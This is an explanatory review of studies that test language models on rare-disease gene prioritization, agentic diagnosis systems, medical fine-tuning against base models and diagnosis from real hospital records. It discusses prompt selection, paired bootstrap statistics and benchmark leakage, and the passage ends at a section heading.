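*Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five general-purpose models on 276 patients whose faulty gene was already known. Each model was given a patient's signs and asked for the 10 or 50 genes most worth testing. GPT-4 did best, including the right gene for 13.9% of patients when it listed ten genes and 17.0% when it listed fifty, so the longer list helped little. For 72 of the patients, all from published case reports, GPT-4's list of fifty included the right gene 29.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for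 Phen2Gene, an older program that ranks genes from a database of signs.

The models favoured well-studied genes. FOXG1 appeared in 29% of GPT-4's top-50 results, although none of the patients had a fault in it. GPT-4 never suggested TAF1, which was responsible in 14 patients. GPT-3.5 also suggested genes that don't exist, counting up from the real gene OPA1 to an invented OPA50. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* reports the same bias towards well-studied genes, and that the order of the input affected the ranking.

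The answers also varied between runs, even though Kim and colleagues had set the models' randomness to zero. They asked every question three times. Of the questions that a GPT model answered correctly at least once, it answered 27.5% incorrectly in another run.

GPT-4's top-50 accuracy was 18.2% with HPO terms and 11.7% with a doctor's prose. Kim and colleagues concluded that models do better with terms, but the two groups of patients differed. Of the 125 patients with prose descriptions, 72 came from one journal's articles, and GPT-4 almost always failed on patients from that source. Applying its success rate for each source to this mix of patients gives about 12%, so the format may have made little difference.

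### The comparison with Exomiser

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, with 5,213 patients from published reports covering 378 genetic diseases. They gave seven language models and Exomiser the same signs, about 16 per patient, and no genetic data.

| System | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 10 |
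|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, signs only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (best general-purpose model) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (best medical model) | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Medfound-176B (medical model) | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

All three medical models did worse than all four general-purpose ones. Medfound scored so low that it probably failed to produce usable lists. Its developers had fine-tuned another version for diagnosis, but Reese and colleagues couldn't obtain it.

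Scoring free-text diagnoses is difficult. In an earlier study of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two raters agreed on only 66% of scores. Reese and colleagues therefore used software to match each answer to an entry in Mondo, a catalogue of diseases. They counted a slightly broader name as correct, such as "geleophysic dysplasia" for "geleophysic dysplasia 2", because signs alone may not distinguish the subtypes.

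Several of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which makes both Exomiser and Mondo, so this isn't an independent test of Exomiser. They did publish the prompts and responses, so others can check the scoring. The test also didn't use Exomiser's main strength, analysing genetic data. With that data, it had ranked the right gene first for 82.6% of 4,877 diagnosed patients in the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme.

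The language models in the two studies, GPT-4 and o1-preview, are now several generations old, and neither could consult a database during the main tests. Later developers tried to supply the missing knowledge by training it into a model or by connecting the model to existing tools.

### GP-GPT

In *GP-GPT*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three of Meta's Llama models on text about genes, proteins and diseases, much of it from the disease catalogue OMIM. They tested the models on more than 1,000 gene–disease pairs, also from OMIM, with questions such as "What are genes related to Currarino syndrome?"

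| Model | Gene–phenotype accuracy | Phenotype–gene accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GP-GPT large | 53.3% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, its base model | 49.2% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4 | 39.2% | 87.7% |
| BioGPT-Large | 27.0% | 82.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the score on one measure by four points and lowered the other by one. The gain is hard to interpret because the training data implicitly contained the test pairs. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test internal validation. Some questions also contain the answer, such as one asking for the gene behind "nephropathy due to CFHR5 deficiency". For Currarino syndrome, whose name doesn't include the gene, GP-GPT answered with a nonexistent gene, CURS.

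In a second test, the models read a text and answered yes or no on whether a gene and a disease were related. The best GP-GPT version was right 31.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Neither test involved patients.

### How DeepRare works

Zhao and colleagues' DeepRare system uses the second approach. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, coordinates more than 40 tools and sources without additional training.

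1. If the input is a doctor's prose, a language model extracts the signs and a second program matches them to HPO terms.
2. The system searches the web, medical papers and disease databases, and looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases.
3. Two older diagnostic programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, suggest diseases from the signs. If there is an exome, Exomiser ranks the variants.
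4. The coordinating model drafts a list of diagnoses, looks up each disease and checks it against the patient. If it rejects them all, the system starts again with a wider search.
5. It writes a ranked list with reasons and links to sources, after a program has removed links that don't work.

The tools raised GPT-4o's average top-1 accuracy on five public sets of cases from 26.1% alone to 54.7% as DeepRare's coordinator. Retrieval doesn't always help. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ten most relevant entries from a list of genes and signs, its accuracy fell. DeepRare retrieves whole patient cases with similar combinations of signs, and it also has the rankings from the older programs.

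### DeepRare's accuracy

Its developers did the testing themselves, with GPT-4o deciding whether a diagnosis matched the recorded one. These are the top-1 results from signs alone.

| Source of cases | Cases | DeepRare | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers (MME) | 40 | 70.0% | 42.5% |
| Published papers (LIRICAL) | 370 | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| Gene–disease database (DDD) | 2,283 | 43.0% | 39.4% |
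| Uploaded by researchers (RAMEDIS) | 624 | 72.6% | 42.5% |
| Family data-sharing site (MyGene2) | 146 | 72.6% | 45.2% |
| Clinic in Hannover | 88 | 57.0% | 47.7% |
| Hospital records from Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 1,875 | 29.2% | 20.0% |
| Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 975 | 58.3% | 43.4% |

Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare averages 57.18% across every set except Xinhua, but this average gives the 40 MME cases as much weight as the 2,283 DDD cases. Weighting every case equally lowers the average to about 44% and DeepRare's lead over the next best system from 24 points to 15. The DDD cases come from a database linking genes to diseases and cover 2,150 diseases, so most look more like summaries of a disease than descriptions of individual patients. On this set, PhenoBrain, one of the tools DeepRare uses, included the right disease in its top five for 63.1% of cases, compared with 56.7% for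 DeepRare.

This comparison omits Exomiser, although Reese and colleagues found it better than language models on signs alone. The tests with exomes include it. On 168 patients from Xinhua, DeepRare's top-1 accuracy rose from 39.9% with signs alone to 69.1% with exomes, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. On 162 patients from a children's hospital in Hunan, DeepRare scored 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0%, a difference of about nine patients. Since DeepRare uses Exomiser to rank the variants, these differences show how much the rest of the system adds.

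Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 cases from Xinhua. DeepRare put the right disease first in 64.4% of cases and the doctors in 54.6%. The doctors could search the web, but they saw only the list of HPO terms, which averages four for Xinhua patients, and they couldn't examine or question the patients. DeepRare's case bank held 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital. The result is impressive for a system working from so little information, but a consultation gives a doctor much more information.

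Ten specialists checked the references DeepRare gave in 180 cases and judged 95.4% of the references accurate, meaning reliable and relevant to its diagnosis. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes this as 95.4% agreement with DeepRare's "reasoning chains". That is a broader claim, because a reference can accurately describe a disease the patient doesn't have. Some of the rejected references were invented web addresses, even though a program checks the links.

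Three specialists also classified 200 cases in which the right disease wasn't in DeepRare's top five. In 41%, the system had weighed the evidence badly, for example by overweighting a common antibody and underweighting a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, a much more specific clue. In another 38.5%, it chose a disease that looks nearly the same as the right one, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome instead of CTCF-related disorder. More medical literature wouldn't necessarily fix those errors, but a genetic test might. Factual errors in the reasoning accounted for 2.5%.

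### Published cases as test questions

Researchers like published case reports as test cases because the diagnosis is known and the signs are well described. But a language model's training data may include the report and its diagnosis. All of Reese and colleagues' cases came from published papers, so their scores for language models may be too high. Exomiser's scores could be too high as well, since its disease data also come partly from the literature.

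Kim and colleagues tried to check for leakage with 130 patients from papers published after 2023. Accuracy was 44.4% on these new cases, higher than on the old ones, but they had found the new papers by searching for gene names, which probably favoured well-known genes. They also compared results gene by gene and concluded that leakage wasn't a significant concern. A test with newly diagnosed, unpublished patients would be more convincing.

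DeepRare has a second possible source of leakage because it can search while it works. Its case bank includes 49,685 published cases. Zhao and colleagues removed identical matches with the test patients, but that wouldn't catch a second report of the same patient with slightly different signs, or stop a web search from finding the original paper. The Xinhua results are better evidence on this point because the records were private and the researchers used only models running locally. DeepRare still scored 58.3%, compared with 42.4% for DeepSeek-V3 alone, though a hospital without a large archive of its own might see a smaller gain.

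Published cases also tend to be typical. Reese and colleagues cite a study with 63 textbook-like descriptions, in which top-10 accuracy was 81% to 89%, compared with the 36.8% that o1-preview reached on their own case reports. Training can make a model depend on such regularities. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning improved results on familiar kinds of cases but often worsened them on patients from other sources, including rare-disease patients at Xinhua. The models had probably memorised particular pairs of diseases and symptoms.

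### Results from 2026

Newer systems still combine language models with older programs. Lee, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested *LA-MARRVEL*, which adds a language model to the ranking of patients' genes, on three groups of real patients. It raised top-1 accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points over established tools. Most of the gain came from giving the model a structured description of the patient's signs and the signs of each candidate disease, instead of just the disease's name.

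All of these tests assume that the patient has a rare disease, which a family doctor doesn't know at the start. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026), which introduces a system called Hygieia, reports that even advanced models used for rare diseases couldn't reliably tell them from common ones. DeepRare's developers intend it mainly for patients whose doctors already suspect a rare disease. If a system that always answers with a rare disease were used on everyone with fatigue or joint pain, it would be wrong nearly every time and could lead to many unnecessary tests.

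There are early signs of benefit to patients. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (June 2026) described a study in which a model helped people whose illness had gone unexplained for years. Measuring accuracy also requires counting the patients who got no answer or a wrong one. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) judged that the clinical impact of DeepRare "remains to be proven".

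## Medical models compared with the general models they were built from

In Reese and colleagues' rare-disease test, all three specialised medical models did worse than all four general-purpose ones. But the models differed in size, age and design, so the result can't show what effect the medical training had. A medical model's performance may also reflect the strength of the general model it was built from, so comparing each medical model with its own base is a fairer test.

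Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with the general models they were built from. The two models in each pair have the same design and number of parameters, and the medical model is the general one after further training. Any consistent difference between them therefore comes from that training.

| Medical model | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B and 70B | Llama 2 | PubMed papers, clinical guidelines |
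| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 | General conversations, 20,000 PubMed articles, 4,000 MedQA questions |
| Med42-v1 70B | Llama 2 | Medical question sets, flashcards, general question-and-answer sites |
| Med42-v2 8B and 70B | Llama 3 Instruct | Much the same kinds of text as Med42-v1 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B and 70B | Llama 3 (8B), Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | Undisclosed |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | PubMed articles |
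| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Llama 2 Chat | PubMed papers |

The number before the B is the number of parameters in billions. "Instruct" and "Chat" mark models that their makers have already trained to answer questions, whereas plain Llama 2 only continues text. The medical models' further training isn't always purely medical, which complicates the comparison a little. Clinical Camel and Med42-v1 were also trained to answer in conversation, so they could score higher than plain Llama 2 without having any more medical knowledge.

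### A separate prompt for each model

A model's score can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with medicine, such as the punctuation after the word "Question". Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for the best prompt for each model separately. They drew ten formats at random from many possible combinations of headings, brackets and spacing, and added one they had written by hand. They combined these 11 formats with ten random sets of three worked examples to make 110 prompts. They tried each prompt on up to 500 practice questions and used the best one for the real test. If a model's developers had recommended a full format for multiple-choice questions, as BioMistral's had, Jeong and colleagues used that format and searched only for the best examples.

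The best prompt formats for a medical model and its general model could be very similar. On one set of clinical questions, with the same instructions, the best format for Clinical Camel put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while the best format for Llama 2 put hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

The search through 110 prompts measures what each model can do under good conditions, but a doctor wouldn't try that many before asking about a patient. If medical training made a model less sensitive to wording, the search could hide that advantage. However, giving both models a prompt chosen for only one of them would mix the effect of the training with the effect of the prompt's punctuation.

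### How the paired bootstrap separates a win from a tie

Suppose that two invented models answer the same ten questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

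The medical model scores 70% and its base 50%, a lead of 20 percentage points. The bootstrap tests how far luck could explain this lead by repeatedly drawing ten questions at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. One draw might be questions 6, 2, 9, 6, 1, 4, 5, 10, 6 and 3. The medical model has one fewer correct answer than its base in this draw, which puts it 10 points behind. Another draw might be 2, 8, 8, 3, 5, 7, 1, 2, 10 and 6, which puts it 40 points ahead.

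Jeong and colleagues made 10,000 such draws for each comparison and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the differences. They counted a win for the medical model if the whole range was above zero, a loss if it was all below zero, and a tie if it included zero. In the example, the range runs from −20 to +60 points, so the 20-point lead counts as a tie.

The method is paired because each draw takes both models' answers to the same question. This makes it more sensitive. Suppose that there are 500 questions, that the medical model alone gets 40 right and its base alone gets 20, and that both are right on 330 and both wrong on 110. The scores are 74% and 70%. If b and c are the numbers of questions that only one of the models gets right, n is the number of questions and d is the difference in accuracy, the margin of error is roughly

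1.96 × √(((b + c) / n − d²) / n)

or 3.0 points here. The lead is then between 1 and 7 points, which is a win. Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of questions would give a margin of

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. That is 5.6 points, and the same lead would look like a tie.

A tie doesn't prove that two models are equally good. The medical genetics test set has only 100 questions, so a real improvement of five points would usually go unnoticed. On the other hand, Jeong and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons. If two models were equally good, about one comparison in forty would come out as a win by chance.

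### Results by setting

The knowledge questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam benchmark. The questions about clinical notes came from eight other datasets. "Three examples" means the prompt contained three solved questions.

| Setting | Comparisons | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
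| Knowledge, three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Notes, no examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Notes, three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Knowledge, after supervised fine-tuning | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Notes, after supervised fine-tuning | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes when given three examples, with 8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses in only 30 comparisons. Most full-length notes left no room for examples in the models' input, so Jeong and colleagues could use only three of the eight sets. In two of them, the model has to work out what an abbreviation means, such as whether "RA" is rheumatoid arthritis or the right atrium of the heart. In the third, it has to judge whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note. None of these tasks is diagnosis, although reading doctors' shorthand worse after medical training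 is still a poor result. Each set also has roughly 1,400 to 3,500 test questions, enough for small differences to avoid a tie.

Clinical Camel and Med42-v1 account for 13 of the 21 wins on notes when the prompt contained no examples. Both come from plain Llama 2, which may not give a usable answer without an example to follow. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel won none of its three comparisons and lost two. Med42-v1 won two and tied the third, so its advantage didn't come only from giving usable answers. On knowledge questions, BioMistral was the only medical model that won more often than it lost both with and without examples, but its scores were fairly low.

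Many of the losses were also formatting failures. Under the strict scoring, a reply that matched more than one option counted as wrong, and BioMedGPT-LM's replies to questions about notes were often refusals or irrelevant. When Jeong and colleagues instead took the option letter the model gave the highest probability, the share of losses on knowledge questions with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while the share of wins hardly changed, at 11.2%. So medical training seems to have damaged the models' knowledge less than the main table suggests, but it still rarely improved it. Warner and colleagues wrote a more forgiving scoring program because newer medically fine-tuned models were also more likely to give the right answer in the wrong format.

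The results are most favourable to medical training after supervised fine-tuning, in which Jeong and colleagues trained both models in each pair on practice questions from the same set before testing them. The medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons on knowledge questions and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points. Further training on medical text therefore seems to give a slightly better starting point for learning to pass exams. The medical models showed no such gain on notes, where 68 of 75 comparisons were ties. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters to save computation, and training all the parameters might give a different result.

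An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), is often cited with slightly different figures. It compared seven medical models with their bases, on knowledge questions only. With three examples, the medical models won 12.1% of the time, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The knowledge results in the extended paper cover the same seven models and have the same individual results. They exclude the Med42 models, which had trained on those question sets. The earlier percentages match an average that weights each model equally, and the later ones match an average that weights each comparison equally. The two papers are therefore one piece of evidence about exam knowledge, and the extended paper adds results on clinical notes and fine-tuning.

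### What happens with one fixed prompt

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison as many developers had done it, choosing the best prompt for the medical model and giving the same prompt to its base model.

Clinical Camel's results against Llama 2 depended on the prompts. When each model had its own prompt, Clinical Camel won none of 11 comparisons on knowledge questions with three examples and lost four. When both models used the prompt that worked best for Clinical Camel, it won six and lost none. Clinical Camel was the same model in both tests, and its apparent improvement came from giving Llama 2 a prompt that was not chosen for it.

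Leaving out the statistical test inflates the results further, because even a tiny lead then counts as a win. With both shortcuts, and no examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on notes. Developers could easily report such an improvement in good faith, because they naturally look for prompts that suit their own model and may not do the same for the model they compare it with. Jeong and colleagues reviewed nine families of medical models. The developers of six had compared their model with its base model, but only those of BioMistral and Meditron had even partly allowed for the effect of the prompt.

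### Case challenges from medical journals

Medical journals publish case challenges, in which readers choose the answer to a question about a patient. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, used 140 of these from *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They chose the cases because the medical models had probably not trained on them.

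| Medical model | JAMA | NEJM | General-purpose model | JAMA | NEJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 66.4% | 74.1% | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 65.0% | 74.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 17.9% | 30.0% | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| Med42-v1 70B | 52.9% | 56.5% | Llama 2 70B Chat | 45.7% | 43.5% |
| Clinical Camel 70B | 49.3% | 38.9% | Llama 2 70B Chat | 45.7% | 43.5% |
| BioMistral 7B | 27.9% | 37.2% | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 52.1% | 46.4% |
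| Meditron 7B | 12.9% | 4.9% | Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.3% | 26.8% |

OpenBioLLM-70B got only two more of the 140 JAMA cases right than its general-purpose counterpart, and it did slightly worse on the NEJM cases. The small version did far worse than its general-purpose counterpart, scoring 34 points lower on the NEJM cases.

Only the 70B OpenBioLLM comparison uses the true base model, though. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B was built from plain Llama 3 8B, not the Instruct version that Dorfner and colleagues used, and BioMistral was built from an older version of Mistral. These gaps may therefore exist partly because the general-purpose models were better trained to answer questions. Dorfner and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model. They rearranged the prompt for three models, including Meditron, that had produced nothing comprehensible, but Meditron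 still scored only 4.9%, so far below chance that it must often have failed to choose an option. They gave a 95% interval for each score but did not test the paired differences.

Formatting errors don't fully explain OpenBioLLM-8B's poor results. Jeong and colleagues compared it with the general model Llama 3 8B and took the most probable option letter as its answer, so it couldn't fail to answer. Without examples in the prompt, it still won none of its 13 comparisons on knowledge questions and lost six.

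Med42-v1 again did well on the NEJM cases, where its interval of 51% to 61% was entirely above Llama 2 Chat's 38% to 49%. But Llama 3 8B Instruct, a later general-purpose model with about a ninth as many parameters, scored 64.3% on the same cases, so choosing a newer base model helped more here than medical training did.

Dorfner and colleagues also tested the models on long patient records. In one task the model had to recognise that the record didn't contain the answer. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 91.7% and OpenBioLLM-70B 62.9%, although the two were within three points on questions that the record did answer. The journal version of the study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), reaches the same conclusion about the case challenges and suggests retrieval as a better way to adapt a model to clinical work.

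### MedGemma and Gemma 3

The models in these two studies are now old, and some newer medical models beat the general models they were built from. The best documented example is MedGemma, which Google built from Gemma 3. The exam and general scores below are from the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), and the discharge summary scores are from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

| Test | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
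|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 64.4% | 50.7% | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| MedMCQA | 55.7% | 45.4% | 74.2% | 62.6% |
| PubMedQA | 73.4% | 68.4% | 76.8% | 73.4% |
| MedXpertQA (harder exam questions) | 14.2% | 11.6% | 25.7% | 15.7% |
| Questions on discharge summaries | 79.4% | 78.0% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 39.1% | 43.6% | 60.2% | 67.5% |

This comparison meets the first of Jeong and colleagues' conditions, since Gemma 3 is the model MedGemma was built from, but not the second. Google ran MedGemma on the medical tests with randomness turned off but left Gemma 3 at its default setting. It told the general-purpose models to act as medical assistants, which sometimes improved their answers, but it doesn't describe an equal search for the best prompt for each model. MedGemma 27B's scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA are also labelled "with test-time scaling", meaning extra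 computation while answering, but Gemma 3's aren't. The later report gives a lower MedQA score of 85.3% for a version of MedGemma 27B that also reads images, which is still 10 points above the base model.

Google didn't report whether chance could explain the differences, but the margin-of-error formula for independent scores gives a rough check. For the 4B models, the margin on MedQA is about 4 points, so the gain of nearly 14 points is far too large to be chance. The 5-point gain on PubMedQA is within the margin of 5.6 points, so chance could explain it.

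Google trained MedGemma on about 192,000 practice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, and on another 200,000 questions that a larger model wrote in the same style. The larger model also supplied the answers. MedGemma may therefore have learned a lot about exams, and copied a stronger model, without improving as much at clinical work. MedXpertQA is better evidence because Google used none of its questions in training. The smaller MedGemma gained 2.6 points on it, and the larger gained 10.

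The reports also include AgentClinic, a test closer to a consultation, in which the model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. MedGemma 27B was right in 56.2% of 215 cases based on MedQA, compared with 50.7% for Gemma 3, a difference that could be due to chance. In 200 cases based on hospital records, MedGemma scored 46.0% and Gemma 3 scored 35.2%. This gain of 10.8 points is just larger than the margin of error of about 9.6 points, and is the most encouraging result for diagnosis in the two reports.

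On questions about real discharge summaries, MedGemma had almost no advantage, which fits Jeong and colleagues' findings on notes. On extracting results from laboratory reports, the first MedGemma 27B did worse than Gemma 3 27B on all four sets, in one case scoring 5 out of 100 against Gemma's 52. MedGemma 1.5, a 4B model, beat Gemma 3 4B on all four, but only after Google trained it on reports from three of the same sources. Google also adjusted prompts by hand for MedGemma 1.5 and notes that prompt changes sometimes had a large effect.

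MedGemma's clearest advantage is with images. The 4B model identified tissue types and cancer grades in microscope images with 69.8% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for Gemma 3 4B. On photographs of skin conditions, the scores were 71.8% and 52.5%. MedGemma scored 64.9% at grading diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, while Gemma 3 scored 14.4%, which is worse than guessing. A change of prompt is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Google trained MedGemma on more than 33 million medical images with text, many of them from private collections that Gemma 3 had probably never been trained on. The two older medical image models that Jeong and colleagues tested were trained mainly on published articles. When given three examples, they did better than their base models in only one of 16 comparisons.

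General-purpose models also keep improving. Qwen3 VL 4B, which came out about half a year after Gemma 3, scored 76.8% on MedQA without medical specialisation. The same-sized MedGemma 1.5 scored 69.1%, but did better than Qwen on every image test that Google ran on both.

### Other recent medical models

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, came closest to meeting all three conditions with newer models. They fine-tuned six general-purpose models on the same 534,000 medical questions and answers. They then compared each with its base under the same settings, reporting 95% intervals, but did not search for a separate prompt for each model. The average score on four exam-style benchmarks clearly rose for three of the six models.

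| Base model | Change after medical fine-tuning, in points | Clear gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | +5.28 | Yes |
| OLMo 2 32B | +4.92 | Yes |
| Apertus 8B | +3.32 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.58 | No |
| EuroLLM 22B | +0.17 | No |
| EuroLLM 9B | −0.15 | No |

The result for Gemma 3 27B is the most useful because Google built MedGemma 27B from the same model. Google's training raised exam scores by much more, so medical training doesn't guarantee a gain, and the choice of data and method matters a great deal. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues left out one part of their training data at a time, the results clearly fell only when they removed the existing medical question sets, such as MedQA and MedMCQA.

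After fine-tuning, Apertus 70B's score on HealthBench rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but its answers also became longer, and longer answers tend to satisfy more of the marking criteria. Adjusted for length, the scores were 35.7% and 40.3%, about half the original gain. Fine-tuning also lowered the scores of four of the six models by 17.6 to 31.4 points on a test of following precise instructions, such as a required length or format.

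Warner and colleagues reached the most positive conclusion. They tested six recent medical models, including MedGemma and the Chinese Baichuan series, and found that they generally outperformed their general-purpose counterparts. Baichuan-M2, with 32 billion parameters, beat some much larger general-purpose models. Warner and colleagues call the improvements over base models "near-Pareto", meaning that the medical versions gained on some benchmarks and lost on almost none. But they used the same prompt for every model on each benchmark, which doesn't meet the second of Jeong and colleagues' conditions. The larger Baichuan-M3 came third on their open-ended tasks, behind the general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1.

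Smaller studies still report gains on exams. *Tug of Watts* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model directly with the general-purpose model it was built from, Qwen3-14B. Fine-tuning raised the average score on a group of exam-style benchmarks from 74.73% to 81.03%. Each score has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, but separate standard errors are not a paired test, which would compare the two models' results on the same questions. The benchmarks also include no clinical notes.

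## Diagnosis from real hospital records

Unlike an exam question, a hospital record contains whatever the staff wrote down and measured, and it includes a test result only if a doctor ordered the test. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested five models on the records of 2,400 real patients. Clinical Camel and Meditron, two of the five, are specialised medical models from the comparisons above. All five derive from Llama 2, a 2023 model, so their scores are out of date. The method is still useful because it checks each step towards a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis.

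### From records to test cases

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database covering almost 300,000 patients of a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Hager and colleagues chose people who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four diseases:

- appendicitis (957 patients)
- cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (648)
- pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas (538)
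- diverticulitis, inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel (257)

Standard tests can tell these diseases apart. A record often names the disease in several places, so the researchers had to remove the diagnosis. They excluded patients whose history already mentioned the disease, most of whom had come from another hospital. They kept the findings in each radiology report but cut the radiologist's conclusion, and replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with underscores. They also excluded patients whose records lacked a physical examination, laboratory results or an abdominal scan. The dataset, MIMIC-CDM, includes 138,788 laboratory results and 5,959 radiology reports.

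The models worked in two settings. In the full-information setting, a model received the history, examination, relevant laboratory results and abdominal scan reports at once, and only had to name the disease. In the other, it started with the history alone and had to ask for everything else.

The study tested three general-purpose models, Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM, in both settings. It tested the medical models Clinical Camel and Meditron only in the full-information setting. Neither had extensive training in following instructions, and on the longer task they produced nonsensical, repetitive text. The study therefore can't show whether medical training helps a model choose the right tests. It didn't include GPT-4 or Med-PaLM 2 because the database's rules prohibited sending records to outside companies.

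### One patient, step by step

This patient is invented, but the steps follow Hager and colleagues' procedure for the setting in which the model must ask.

1. A program gives the model its instructions and the patient's history, which is a day of fever, vomiting and pain under the right ribs that began after a heavy meal.
2. The model writes down its thoughts and requests a physical examination. The program interrupts it there, because it might otherwise make up the result, and adds the whole examination from the record. The patient is tender under the right ribs.
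3. The model requests a complete blood count and a liver function panel. The program looks up which tests belong to each and returns the first result on file for every one. The white cell count is high.
4. The model requests a surgeon's opinion, which isn't available. The program records this as a hallucinated tool and reminds the model that it can request an examination, laboratory tests or imaging.
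5. The model requests an abdominal ultrasound. The report describes gallstones, a thickened gallbladder wall and fluid around the gallbladder.
6. The model diagnoses acute cholecystitis and recommends antibiotics and an operation to remove the gallbladder.

Only the first diagnosis in the answer counts, but any medically correct name for it is accepted. "Gallstones" would be wrong here because many people have gallstones without inflammation. The model does not have to continue to step 5, so it could have given a diagnosis after the blood tests without requesting the scan.

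### Accuracy compared with physicians

Four hospital physicians diagnosed 80 of the patients, 20 with each disease, from the same full information as the models. Hager and colleagues mixed in 20 patients with other conditions so the physicians wouldn't notice that the study covered only four diseases. Three German physicians with two to four years' experience averaged 87.5%, and an American with 29 years' experience scored 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points lower than the physicians.

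The gap varied by disease. Three of the four physicians diagnosed all 20 appendicitis patients correctly, and most models matched the physicians on this disease. The models did significantly worse than the physicians on cholecystitis and diverticulitis (P < 0.001 for both). Meditron did at least as well as the other models on three of the four diseases, but it failed on cholecystitis because it usually answered just "gallstones".

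These are the average scores on the full dataset. The last column gives the accuracy for appendicitis alone when the model had to request information.

| Model | Full information | Model must ask | Appendicitis, model must ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 82.0% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 78.4% |
| Clinical Camel (medical) | 73% | – | – |

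Having to ask for information lowered the models' accuracy by 11 to 13 points. Appendicitis was the easiest disease to diagnose, probably because 83% of the appendicitis patients had radiology reports directly describing a swollen or fluid-filled appendix. OASST diagnosed pancreatitis correctly only 44.1% of the time.

Clinical Camel had the highest score on the full dataset, but in the 80-patient comparison it was significantly better than only Llama 2 Chat (P = 0.01), not OASST or WizardLM. Meditron wasn't significantly better than any of the three. Jeong and colleagues' tests on question sets drawn from clinical notes had similarly mixed results. Every patient in the dataset had one of the four diseases, so the scores don't measure how often a model would diagnose appendicitis in someone with a harmless stomach ache.

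### Missing tests and treatments

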